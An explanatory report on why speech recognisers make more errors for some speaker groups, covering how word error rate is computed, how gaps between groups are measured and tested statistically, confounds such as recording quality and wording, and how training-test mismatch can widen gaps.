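# Training and test data mismatch as a source of unequal speech recognition performance across speaker groups

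## What is a mismatch between training and test data in speech recognition?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software, also called a recogniser, turns recorded speech into text for uses such as dictation, captions, voice assistants and medical notes. It makes more errors for some speaker groups than for others. A speaker group is a set of speakers who share an attribute that a dataset records, such as gender, accent, ethnicity, age or a speech disorder. One explanation for the unequal error is mismatch, a difference between the data used to train a recogniser and the data used to test it. On this account, a recogniser trained on audiobooks will do badly with phone calls, and worst with callers who sound least like the audiobook narrators. How plausible this explanation is depends on what a recogniser learns from its training data.

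### From waveform to text

Suppose someone takes two seconds to say "turn the kitchen lights off at ten" into a phone. The microphone produces a waveform, which is a list of air-pressure readings. Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022 and that many later systems reuse, works with 16,000 readings per second, so the utterance starts out as 32,000 numbers. The software then cuts the waveform into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and computes how much energy each window holds in 80 frequency bands (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). The result is a spectrogram of about 200 columns with 80 numbers in each. Whisper computes the spectrogram with a fixed formula, but some other designs learn their features from training. The model introduced in *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues,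 2020), for example, does this with a small neural network that processes the raw waveform.

The encoder, a large neural network, then turns the columns into a shorter sequence of vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds in Whisper. Each vector depends on the surrounding sound as well as its own slice. Training adjusts the encoder's weights until the vectors separate sounds that change the text ("kitchen" from "chicken") and, ideally, are unaffected by differences that don't, such as the pitch of the voice or the hum of a refrigerator. How much these differences still affect the vectors depends on which voices and background noises the training recordings contained.

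The decoder turns the vectors into words. In Whisper and many other systems it produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole transcript is a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, H)$$

Here $x$ is the audio, $H$ the encoder's vectors, $y_t$ the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. Each factor depends on the preceding words as well as the sound, so the decoder also learns from its transcripts which words tend to follow which. Such a decoder therefore contains an implicit language model, as Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025) put it in their survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*.

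A simpler and faster decoder, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), labels each time step independently of the other labels and so learns little about word order. Its users often add a separate language model, trained on text alone, and combine the two scores:

$$\log P(y) = \log P_{\text{AM}}(y \mid x) + \alpha \log P_{\text{LM}}(y)$$

The first term is the recogniser's score, the second is the language model's, and $\alpha$ is a weight the developers tune. The second term can matter a good deal. Baevski and colleagues fine-tuned a recogniser on ten minutes of transcribed speech, then cut its errors on clean test recordings by about a quarter by replacing a simple language model, which counts four-word sequences, with a neural one.

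Many recent systems use a large language model as the decoder, which has learned from written text which wordings are likely before it processes any speech. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng et al., 2025) compares 86 systems, and in its figures for March 2026 at least six of the ten most accurate on short English recordings have such a decoder. The recordings used in training determine which voices, rooms and microphones the encoder can handle, while transcripts and other training text determine which phrasings the decoder treats as likely.

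### Counting the errors

The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER). It is the smallest number of word substitutions ($S$), deletions ($D$) and insertions ($I$) that separate the output from a correct transcript, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript ($N$):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose the recogniser turns the request about the lights into "turn on the chicken lights off ten". Lining up the two versions gives:

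| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct transcript | turn | – | the | kitchen | lights | off | at | ten |
| Output | turn | on | the | chicken | lights | off | – | ten |
| Error | | insertion | | substitution | | | deletion | |

The correct transcript has seven words, so the WER is 3/7, or 43%. WER can exceed 100%. If a speaker says only "stop" and the system outputs "it's top up", there are one substitution and two insertions for a single spoken word, so the WER is 300%. The WER for a speaker group is the total number of errors across all its speakers divided by the total number of words they said. Some studies, especially of languages written without spaces between words, report a character error rate instead, which counts errors in characters rather than words.

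WER also counts differences that no reader would mind. Radford and colleagues standardise spelling, numbers and punctuation before counting errors. This cut the measured WER by up to half on several test sets, usually because of a quirk in how the transcripts were written. WER doesn't weight errors by their consequences either, so "chicken" and the missing "at" each count as one error.

*I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) describes the consequences of recognition errors for 30 African American users of voice technology, who kept a diary for two weeks. One participant's phone called the wrong person. Another's message was sent with the opposite of the intended meaning, and a third, after correcting a dictated text word by word, remarked that "I might as well have typed it out myself". Of the 30, 28 (93%) said they changed the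 way they spoke to be understood, and 23 (77%) reported frustration when errors occurred. The researchers chose people who already experienced errors and attributed them to their own way of speaking, so these percentages don't represent African Americans in general. Speakers who have learned to over-articulate and avoid slang make an effort that other users don't have to make, and a WER computed on their adjusted speech would not measure that effort.

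The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) gives two higher-stakes examples. In medical dictation, error rates are higher for accented speech, and the errors include wrong drug names and doses. In automatically scored job interviews, commercial recognisers transcribe second-language speakers less accurately.

### The stages of training

In supervised training, developers pair recordings with transcripts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make those transcripts more probable. Good human transcripts are expensive, so developers also have an existing recogniser transcribe audio and train the new model on the result. *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes an encoder that the Qwen Team at Alibaba pretrained on about 40 million hours of speech with machine-made transcripts. *Granary* (2025), an open training set for 25 European languages,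 contains about 643,000 hours of speech after filtering, transcribed by Whisper. Radford and colleagues had tried to remove machine-made transcripts from Whisper's own training data so that the model would not learn the style of those transcripts.

Self-supervised pretraining needs no transcripts. For wav2vec 2.0, Baevski and colleagues masked about half of the time steps in each recording and trained the network to pick the true content of each gap from a set that also held 100 decoys. They pretrained a model this way on 53,000 hours of untranscribed audiobooks, then fine-tuned it, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. With only ten minutes of transcribed speech (48 recordings) for fine-tuning and a separate language model, it reached a WER of 4.8% on clean audiobook recordings. Those ten minutes were in-domain data, meaning they came from the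 same corpus or setting as the test.

A current recogniser may go through all of these stages. Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes self-supervised pretraining of the encoder, then training on speech transcribed by several older recognisers. The developers next attached a large language model and trained the combination on roughly 20 million hours of speech, then on about one million hours of better quality, and then fine-tuned it. To select the better data, they discarded every recording on which another recogniser disagreed with the existing transcript by a WER of more than 30%. This is a sensible way to catch bad transcripts, but it presumably also discards more speech from any group that the checking recogniser transcribes poorly, so the final training set may not represent the speakers in the original collection.

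### Two kinds of mismatch

Radford and colleagues compared a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobooks, with Whisper, which was trained on 680,000 hours of varied audio from the web and none of the test corpora's own training data. Both models had a WER of 2.7% on clean LibriSpeech recordings. On Switchboard, a corpus of telephone conversations, the audiobook model's WER was 28.3% and Whisper's was 13.8%. On interviews with African American speakers, the figures were 35.6% and 16.2%. The range of the training data is the most likely reason that the audiobook model's WER was about twice Whisper's on these two corpora, although the models also differ in design. Mismatch is probably not the whole explanation, since Whisper's WER on the interviews was still six times its WER on audiobooks. Spontaneous speech may simply be harder to transcribe.

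Training and test data can mismatch in two ways, which need different remedies. A recording-condition mismatch is a difference in microphone, channel, noise or speaking style. A speaker-population mismatch is a difference in who is speaking, such as the share of each accent.

For the effect of the microphone alone there is an unusually clean experiment. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Role of Audio Channels in ASR Performance Degradation*, used a corpus of Hakka, a Chinese language spoken in Taiwan, in which eight microphones had recorded the same people saying the same words at the same moment. They fine-tuned a small Whisper model on one microphone at a time and tested each version on all eight. Some of the character error rates were:

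| Fine-tuned on | Tested on studio condenser microphone | Tested on webcam |
|---|---|---|
| Studio condenser microphone | 1.64% | 4.40% |
| Webcam | 1.14% | 2.32% |
| All microphones except the webcam | 1.04% | 2.48% |

Moving from studio to webcam training almost halved the webcam error, as expected if mismatch were to blame. But webcam training also lowered the error on the studio microphone, and the webcam performed worst whatever the training data. Huang and colleagues conclude that signal quality matters more than mismatch, though their results suggest that both may matter. The webcam error was 2.7 times the studio error after studio training and 2.0 times after webcam training, so matching the data removed some of the webcam's disadvantage but left most of it. Training on the seven other microphones together (last row) helped the webcam nearly as much as training on the webcam itself.

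A speaker-population mismatch occurs when the people using a recogniser differ from those in its training data, even if the recording conditions are the same. Suppose a parent and a small child each ask for the kitchen lights, using the same phone in the same room. The child's shorter vocal tract shifts the pitch and resonances of every vowel, and Lin and colleagues note that standard training sets consist overwhelmingly of adult speech. The child's request therefore contains sounds that were rare in the encoder's training data.

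Outside such arranged cases, the two kinds of mismatch usually occur together. LibriSpeech speakers read prepared prose aloud, and the audio is stored at 16,000 samples per second. Switchboard speakers chat with a stranger about a set topic, with hesitations and interruptions, over telephone lines at 8,000 samples per second, which cannot capture frequencies above 4,000 hertz. The voices, speaking style and equipment therefore all differ between the two corpora. Style and recording conditions can also differ by speaker group within a single collection. Lin and colleagues report that broadcast corpora more often capture women in formal, scripted settings and men in spontaneous conversation, and that recordings of marginalised groups disproportionately come from cheap hardware and echoing rooms. A higher WER for such a group could reflect the speakers, the recording conditions or both, and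 the overall WER is not enough to determine which.

Six corpora recur in research on the problem, and they differ in exactly these respects:

- **LibriSpeech** holds about 1,000 hours of English audiobooks, with one test set of speakers who are easier to recognise ("clean") and one of harder ones ("other").
- **Casual Conversations** is Meta's collection of 846 hours of video in which 3,011 paid participants in the United States talk informally; they gave their own age and gender, and annotators labelled their apparent skin tone.
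- **Fair-Speech**, also from Meta, contains short voice commands from 593 people in the United States who reported their own age, gender, ethnicity and other attributes.
- **CORAAL**, the Corpus of Regional African American Language, consists of long sociolinguistic interviews and is the source of the interview figures above.
- **EdAcc**, the Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus, has about 40 hours of video calls between friends who speak English with many different first- and second-language accents.
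- **Common Voice** is Mozilla's crowdsourced collection in over 100 languages, for which volunteers read sentences aloud and may state their age, gender and accent.

In *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned Meta's recognisers on part of the Casual Conversations corpus and tested them on the rest. WER fell for every group, but the relative gaps in WER between the worst-served and best-served groups stayed about as large as before. Liu and colleagues did not know how much speech from each group the original training videos contained, so they could not rule out a speaker-population mismatch there. The result leaves open whether a mismatch between training and test data widens the gaps between speaker groups or mostly raises everyone's error, and whether fine-tuning on in-domain data closes those gaps.

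## How is a gap between speaker groups measured?

A gap can narrow in percentage points without narrowing in relative terms. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their recognisers on Casual Conversations, the worst-served and best-served groups were fewer percentage points apart, but the relative gaps were about as large as before.

### Three measures

The absolute gap is the worst group's WER minus the best group's, in percentage points. The relative gap is the worst group's WER divided by the best group's, minus one. Both ignore every group in between. Variance across groups takes all of them into account, by averaging the squared distance of each group's WER from the mean of the groups. For $K$ groups with word error rates $W_1, \dots, W_K$ and mean $\bar{W}$:

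$$\text{absolute gap} = W_{\max} - W_{\min} \qquad \text{relative gap} = \frac{W_{\max}}{W_{\min}} - 1 \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(W_k - \bar{W})^2$$

These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a developer has a recogniser and two candidate updates, and tests all three on four groups (the numbers are invented):

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D | Absolute gap | Relative gap | Variance |
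|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 10% | 15% | 15% | 20% | 10 points | 100% | 16.7 |
| Update X | 4% | 8% | 8% | 12% | 8 points | 200% | 10.7 |
| Update Y | 6% | 6% | 15% | 15% | 9 points | 150% | 27.0 |

Update X reduces the absolute gap and the variance but doubles the relative gap. Update Y also reduces the absolute gap but increases the relative gap and the variance. Neither update makes any group worse off.

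If a change cuts every group's WER by the same proportion, the absolute gap shrinks and the relative gap stays the same. Taking the same number of percentage points off every group's WER leaves the absolute gap unchanged but increases the relative gap. Better training data usually lowers every group's WER, so the absolute gap tends to shrink, while the relative gap may well grow.

In *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025) compared how well Dutch recognisers handled native adults reading the news and five other groups reading aloud: native children, native teenagers, non-native teenagers, non-native adults, and people over 65. Adding artificially altered copies of the training recordings lowered the native adults' word error rate (WER) from 9.5% to 6.9%. The average gap between the other groups and the native adults fell slightly, from 30.5 to 30.3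 percentage points, but rose from 321% to 440% when expressed as a proportion of the native adults' WER.

A recogniser that serves everyone badly can also have a small relative gap. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recognisers on Fair-Speech. An audiobook-trained wav2vec 2.0 model had the smallest relative gap between ethnic groups, 58%, but its WER for Black speakers was 41.6%. The larger of two Qwen3-ASR models had the lowest WER for Black speakers, 8.45%, but its relative gap was 203% because its WER for white speakers was only 2.79%. A Black user would be better off with the Qwen model. Ginjala and colleagues recommend publishing each group's WER alongside any relative measure. This seems right, because readers can calculate any kind of gap from the group WERs but can't recover those WERs from a gap alone.

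### Which WER goes in the denominator

Published relative gaps use different denominators. Liu and colleagues divide the difference in WER by the lower WER, as this report does. For one of their recognisers, they report a WER of 11.9% for women and 16.3% for men in Casual Conversations, a relative gap of 37%. Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024), who released Fair-Speech, divide by the higher WER. For one recogniser, they report 6.76% for women and 12.06% for men, a relative gap of 44%. Dividing by the lower WER would make that gap 78%.

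A reader who put the two published figures side by side would conclude that the gender gaps were of similar size, when one is about twice the other. A gap $h$ that uses the higher WER is easy to convert:

$$\text{relative gap} = \frac{h}{1-h}$$

With the unrounded Fair-Speech figure, $h = 0.4395$, this gives 0.78 again. The difference between the two conventions grows with the gap. If one group's WER is ten times another's, the relative gap is 900% when divided by the lower WER and 90% when divided by the higher one. A figure based on the higher WER cannot reach 100%.

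Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, use a third denominator, the average WER over the whole dataset. If men and women counted equally in that average, the Fair-Speech figures would give 56%. A drawback is that the measured gap between two groups then depends on who else is in the dataset.

### Averaging by speaker

The usual WER for a group pools all the words its members said, so talkative speakers count for more. Suppose one speaker in a group of three says 800 words with a WER of 40%, and the other two say 100 words each with a WER of 10%. The pooled WER is 34%, though two of the three speakers have a WER of 10%. Herron and colleagues recommend computing a WER for each speaker and averaging the results, which gives 20%. Each person should count equally if the aim is to measure how well a recogniser serves the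 people in a group.

Their formula calculates a speaker's WER by averaging the WERs of that speaker's utterances. This gives a one-word command the same weight as a long sentence, so a single "stop" transcribed as three wrong words would enter the average as 300%. Dividing the speaker's total errors by the speaker's total words avoids this.

Herron and colleagues also suggest leaving out speakers with extreme error rates, and in their analysis they drop anyone more than three standard deviations from the mean. This stops one faulty recording from dominating a small group's error rate. It may also remove the people whose speech is recognised least accurately, so it seems safer to publish the result with and without the excluded speakers.

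### The bootstrap over speakers

A test set contains only some of the people in a group, and another sample of speakers would have produced a different gap. The bootstrap estimates how different, by treating the available speakers as a stand-in for the population and drawing new samples from them. Liu and colleagues did it as follows for each pair of groups in Casual Conversations:

1. Draw speakers at random from each group, putting each one back before the next draw, until the sample is as large as the original group. Some speakers appear twice or more and others not at all.
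2. Compute both groups' WERs from the drawn speakers' recordings, divide one by the other and subtract one. The result is a relative gap for this sample.
3. Repeat the first two steps 1,000 times and sort the 1,000 gaps from lowest to highest.
4. Take the 25th and the 975th as the ends of a 95% confidence interval.

If the interval excludes zero, the gap is statistically significant, which means that chance in the selection of speakers is unlikely to explain it.

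When estimating the uncertainty of a gap by resampling, it is important to resample whole speakers rather than single utterances. A recogniser that makes errors on one of a person's sentences will probably make errors on the next, so a hundred utterances from one person carry much less information than one utterance each from a hundred people. *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (Liu and Peng, 2019) simulates a comparison of two recognisers on the same 3,000 utterances, with errors correlated within blocks of 30 utterances, as they might be for one speaker. At the strongest correlation tested, 95% intervals from resampled utterances contained the true difference only 41% of the time, compared with 96% for intervals from resampled blocks. On real recordings of meetings, resampling by block roughly doubled the width of the interval.

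### The mixed-effects Poisson model

The bootstrap shows how uncertain a gap is, but it doesn't adjust for anything else that differs between the groups. A regression model can do both. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, treat the number of word errors in utterance $j$ by speaker $i$ as a draw from a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts. Its mean $\lambda_{ij}$ follows

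$$\log \lambda_{ij} = \log N_{ij} + \mu_{f(i)} + r_i + \theta^{\top} x_{ij}$$

Each term on the right multiplies the expected number of errors:

- $\log N_{ij}$ accounts for length. $N_{ij}$ is the number of words in the correct transcript, and an utterance with twice as many words has twice the expected errors.
- $\mu_{f(i)}$ is the group effect, where $f(i)$ is the speaker's group. The difference between two groups' effects, once exponentiated, is the ratio of their WERs with everything else equal. Subtracting one from the ratio gives a relative gap.
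- $r_i$ is the speaker effect, which makes some people easier or harder to recognise than others in their group. The model assumes that these effects follow a normal distribution with mean zero, and estimates its spread from the data. The more speakers differ, the less certain the group effect becomes.
- $\theta^{\top} x_{ij}$ holds the covariates, which are other measured factors such as age, noise level or the wording of the sentence. The model estimates a weight for each one.

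At a base WER of 5%, the expected number of errors in a ten-word command is 0.5. If the speaker's group has a WER 1.39 times that of the base group, the ratio Veliche and colleagues estimated for men relative to women on Fair-Speech, the expected number rises to about 0.7. A speaker effect of 0.4 multiplies that by another 1.49, giving about 1.04 errors.

Liu, Veliche and Peng chose the Poisson distribution partly because a recogniser can make more errors than there are words, which a binomial model would not allow. A weakness of the distribution is that it assumes the variance of the error counts equals their mean. Recognition errors often come in runs, for example when a recogniser repeats a phrase over and over, and this can push the variance above the mean. The speaker effect accounts for the extra variation between people but not between one person's utterances.

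One simulation tested the speaker effect on two groups with the same true WER. With 100 speakers in each group and large differences between speakers, a bootstrap that ignored who was speaking reported a significant gap in 42.6% of runs. The model with the speaker effect did so in 5.2% of runs, close to the 5% that a correct method should produce.

A similar problem appeared in real data. On LibriSpeech's clean test set, which has 20 male and 20 female speakers, men's WER was 0.86 times women's, a significant difference according to the simple bootstrap. On the harder test set, with 16 men and 17 women, it was 1.34 times women's, which was also significant by that method. The model's estimates were similar, at 0.88 and 1.28, but both intervals included 1, so neither set had enough speakers to establish a gender gap.

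### How many speakers are enough

Herron and colleagues give a formula for the number of speakers $n$ that each group needs:

$$n > \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the absolute gap one hopes to detect, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of WER between speakers of the same group. The $z$ values are cut-off points of the normal distribution. The value $z_\alpha$ limits how often the test finds a gap that doesn't exist, and $z_\beta$ sets how often it detects a real one.

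They work an example with a gap of 10 points ($\delta = 0.10$), $\sigma = 0.15$, 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detection, and arrive at about 35 speakers. They describe the test as one-sided, meaning that it looks for a gap in only one direction, chosen in advance. For a one-sided test $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 and $z_\beta$ is 0.842, so

$$n > \frac{2 \times (1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 0.15^2}{0.10^2} \approx 27.8$$

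or 28 speakers. Their answer fits a two-sided test, for which $z_\alpha$ is 1.960 and the formula gives 35.3. The two-sided figure is the better guide here anyway. As Herron and colleagues point out, published studies disagree even on whether recognisers serve women or men worse, so there is rarely a good reason to rule out one direction beforehand.

Because the formula squares $\delta$, halving the gap quadruples the number of speakers needed. A 5-point gap would need about 141 per group. Recording more speech from the same people helps only a little, because it makes each person's WER more precise but doesn't reduce the differences between people. Many groups in existing corpora are too small. Fair-Speech has 17 Middle Eastern or North African speakers, and with two groups of that size and the same $\sigma$, the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 14 points or more.

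Small groups also exaggerate the measures themselves. A group's measured WER is its true WER plus some sampling error, and the sampling error is largest in the smallest groups, which are therefore the likeliest to come out as best or worst by chance. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied this for classifiers, and the same logic applies to WER. In their simulations the absolute gap, the ratio of the highest accuracy to the lowest and the variance all came out too high on average, even when every group had the same true accuracy. For the variance they derive the excess exactly:

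$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured variance}] = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2$$

where $\sigma_k$ is now the standard error of group $k$'s result. Suppose four groups all have a true WER of 10%, three have a standard error of 1 point and the fourth, a small group, has one of 4 points. The true variance is zero, but the measured variance will average (1 + 1 + 1 + 16)/4 = 4.75. The remedy is to subtract the average squared standard error from the measured variance. Bootstrapping the variance requires a further correction, because resampling adds a second round of sampling error. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 equally accurate groups, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals never once included the true variance of zero. With both corrections, more than 99% did.

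Comparing many pairs of groups raises the chance of a false positive. Seven ethnic groups form 21 pairs, and at the 5% level about one of those pairs will look significant even if no gaps exist. Lin and colleagues recommend the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the share of significant results that are false by tightening the threshold as the number of comparisons grows.

### Confounds and their remedies

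A statistically significant gap can have little to do with the attribute that defines the groups. It may instead come from a confound, a factor that affects recognition and happens to differ between the groups in a dataset. In another simulation by Liu, Veliche and Peng, a factor that raised errors by 11% was present in 90% of one group's utterances and 10% of the other's. The groups were otherwise identical, but the simple comparison produced a significant gap in 83% of runs. Including the factor as a covariate brought the rate back to 5%.

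Recording quality is the most obvious confounder, and the best way to control for it is to record everyone in the same way. *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings of self-supervised speech recognition* (2026) uses a corpus of voice commands from the loudspeaker maker Sonos because its recordings are clean and of similar fidelity across speakers. With an existing corpus, researchers can discard the noisiest recordings or add the noise level to the statistical model as a covariate.

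The groups may also have said different things, some of them harder to transcribe. Recordings of the same text remove this difference. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) ran five commercial recognisers on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers, using excerpts matched on length and on the speaker's age and gender. The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, a relative gap of 84%. To approximate recordings of the same text with natural speech, they then compared short phrases that speakers of both races happened to say in identical words, and the gap was equally large.

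As a further check, they measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible next words at each point in a text, as estimated by a language model. Higher perplexity means less predictable wording. The Black speakers' transcripts had lower perplexity (45 against 55 with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model), so their wording should have been easier on average. Some constructions were harder, though. "He a pastor", which is grammatical in African American English, had a perplexity of 305, against 67 for "he's a pastor".

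Speakers in a corpus may not all have read the same text, even when a paper says they did. For Fair-Speech, Veliche and colleagues gave participants broad prompts, such as how they would search for a song, and recorded whatever command each person came up with. Ginjala and colleagues nevertheless describe the corpus as identical sentences read by everyone and conclude that any difference in WER must come from the sound or the model. Differences in wording remain a possible cause of the gaps in that corpus. Where the texts differ, a numerical summary of each sentence's wording can be included in the analysis as a covariate. When Liu, Veliche and Peng added one to their LibriSpeech analysis, the estimated ratio of men's to women's WER on the harder test set fell from 1.28 to 1.19, though with so few speakers neither figure differs reliably from 1.

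A third confound is that every speaker belongs to several groups at once. Herron and colleagues imagine a test set in which 1 in 20 men but only 1 in 100 women have Parkinson's disease, which makes speech harder to recognise. If the WER were 40% for people with the disease and 10% for everyone else, men would average 11.5% and women 10.3%. Men's WER would be 12% higher than women's in relative terms, even though gender itself had no effect.

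Researchers can correct for this by conditioning on the other attributes. They compare men and women who share the same age band, ethnicity, first language and so on, then combine the results. Conditioning can also reveal a gap that exists only in some combinations of attributes. However, each narrow group has few speakers, and the sample-size formula applies to each one. Keeping only speakers with the most common values of the other attributes requires fewer speakers, but the result then applies only to them. Adding the other attributes as covariates in the Poisson model uses all the data, but it assumes that an attribute has the same effect in every group unless the researcher adds terms that let it vary.

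None of these remedies works for a factor that nobody recorded, but Herron and colleagues propose an indirect check. Voices change little during middle age, so a recogniser should do about equally well on speakers of different middle ages, such as 35 and 50. If a dataset shows a large gap between them, something else probably differs between the age groups, and it may be distorting the other comparisons too.

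### When controlling for a factor hides a disadvantage

Adding more controls doesn't always make an estimate more accurate. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) discusses this problem in tests for discrimination in hiring, lending and policing. Such a test can find discrimination where there is none if it leaves out a relevant factor, and it can miss real discrimination if it includes the wrong one.

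One of their examples is a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The Duke Power Company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees, and the Court found that having a diploma had little to do with job performance. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have shown a smaller racial disparity, because it would have compared Black and white employees with the same schooling. But the diploma rule itself disadvantaged Black employees, so controlling for diplomas would have hidden the disparity it caused.

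Noise can affect a comparison of speaker groups much as income can affect a comparison of loan refusals. Suppose poorer speakers have cheaper phones and noisier homes. Controlling for noise gives an estimate of how well the recogniser would handle their voices in equal conditions, which helps an engineer find what the model has failed to learn. The estimate doesn't describe the service these speakers get, because they will go on using the same phones in the same homes. A low income may be a legitimate reason to refuse a loan, but a noisy room doesn't make anyone less entitled to an accurate transcript. Controlling for wording raises the same issue. If speakers of a dialect use grammar that the recogniser handles badly, a test in which everyone reads the same standard sentences will understate the recogniser's errors on their everyday speech.

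Whether to control for a factor depends on why the groups differ in it. If one group's recordings are noisier only because the researchers visited on a windy day, the noise is unrelated to the group and the analysis should remove its effect. If the difference is part of how the group normally speaks or records, its members experience the gap measured without the control. To test whether mismatch explains a gap, a researcher needs to measure it both with and without the control. If a relative gap of 60% fell to 20% after controlling for recording quality, recording conditions would be a likely cause of much of the gap, but the speakers' actual disadvantage would still be 60%.

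## How can a mismatch hurt some speakers more than others?

Training does not set a recogniser a separate target for each speaker group. The usual objective is the pooled loss, which averages error over all training utterances, whoever spoke them. If group $g$ contributed a share $\pi_g$ of the utterances and the average loss on them is $L_g$, then

$$L = \sum_g \pi_g L_g$$

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the pooled loss $L$. Suppose one adjustment would raise the loss on group A by 1 unit and lower the loss on group B by 5. If each group contributed half of the speech, $L$ would change by 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2, so training would favour the adjustment. If A contributed 90%, $L$ would change by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.4, so training would avoid the adjustment, even though it would lower B's loss by five times as much as it would raise A's.

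The resulting compromise can heavily favour the larger group. Suppose a recogniser can store only one reference value for a vowel. Group A pronounces the vowel at 0 on some scale, group B pronounces it at $d$, and the loss is the squared distance from the reference value. The pooled loss is lowest when the reference value is $\pi_B d$, the average pronunciation in the training data, which gives a loss of $\pi_B^2 d^2$ for A and $\pi_A^2 d^2$ for B. If A supplies 90% of the training data and B supplies 10%, these losses are $0.01d^2$ and $0.81d^2$, so B's loss is 81 times A's.

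A large neural network may not need this compromise, because it has enough weights to handle both pronunciations if it can infer from the rest of the utterance which one is likely. B's small share can still do harm if it leaves the network with too few examples of B's pronunciation. In that case, more speech from B would help even if B's share stayed at 10%.

### A limit on one group's error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model can do on data unlike its training data. Applied to one speaker group, and leaving out a term for the uncertainty of small samples, the limit is

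$$\varepsilon_g(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S, g) + \lambda_g$$

- $\varepsilon_g(h)$ is the error of model $h$ on the group's speech, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is its error on speech of the kind used in training.
- $d(S, g)$ is the distance between the two kinds of speech. Take any two models that training could have produced, and compare how often they disagree on each kind. The distance is twice the largest difference between those two rates. It is large when models that agree on the training speech disagree on the group's speech, because the training data then give little reason to prefer one model over the other.
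- $\lambda_g$ is the lowest total error, on both kinds of speech together, that any single model of this design could reach.

The last term matters when the same sound stands for different words in different accents. If one speaker's "red" sounds like another's "raid", a model that classifies each vowel in isolation must get one of them wrong, and $\lambda_g$ is high. A model that also uses the rest of the speaker's accent could recognize both words correctly.

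Ben-David and colleagues also cover training on a mixture of two kinds of data, and this version brings in the group shares. If group $g$ supplied a share $\pi_g$ of the mixture, and $\varepsilon_{\text{pool}}(h)$ is the average error over the whole mixture, then

$$\varepsilon_g(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{pool}}(h) + (1-\pi_g)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda\right)$$

where $d$ and $\lambda$ now compare the group with all the other speakers. Say the average error is 5% and the final bracket comes to 10 percentage points. A group with 90% of the data can then have an error of at most 6%, while a group with 10% of the data can have an error of up to 14%.

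These are upper limits, so the smaller group's actual error may be well below its limit. The proofs also concern yes-or-no classification, so researchers cannot plug in WERs to get a prediction. The theory does show what to look for, which is how far a group's speech is from the training data and whether one model could handle both.

### Three patterns of damage

A mismatch can raise every group's error without being the reason that the groups differ. Take two groups whose WERs are 5% and 6% when training and test data match, and three ways in which a mismatch might raise them (the numbers are invented):

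| | Group A | Group B | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched data | 5% | 6% | 1 point | 20% |
| Mismatch adds ten points | 15% | 16% | 1 point | 7% |
| Mismatch doubles the WER | 10% | 12% | 2 points | 20% |
| Mismatch interacts with group | 10% | 18% | 8 points | 80% |

A bad connection that dropped one word in ten for everybody would produce roughly the ten-point rise. Only the interaction, in which the mismatch doubles A's WER and triples B's, increases both gaps. We would expect this pattern if B's speech is further from the training data than A's.

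Whether mismatch and speaker group interact depends on the scale used to compare error rates. If mismatch doubles every group's error rate, the gap between groups widens in percentage points. The mixed-effects Poisson model shows no interaction in this case, because it works with the logarithm of the error rate, and doubling adds the same amount to every group's logarithm.

In Liu and colleagues' Casual Conversations results, fine-tuning lowered WERs but left the relative gaps similar, which looks like the doubling row in reverse. If the original mismatch had interacted strongly with speaker group, removing it should have narrowed those gaps too.

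Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, found that error rates nearly doubled in real data, though from a different cause. To make a recogniser more efficient, they removed layers from its Whisper encoder, retrained the component that links the encoder to a large language model, and tested the result on Fair-Speech. With eight of the 32 layers removed, WER rose from 13.7% to 26.5% for Asian speakers and from 27.2% to 51.0% for Black speakers. The absolute gap between the two groups grew from 13.5 to 24.5 points, while the relative gap fell from 99% to 92%.

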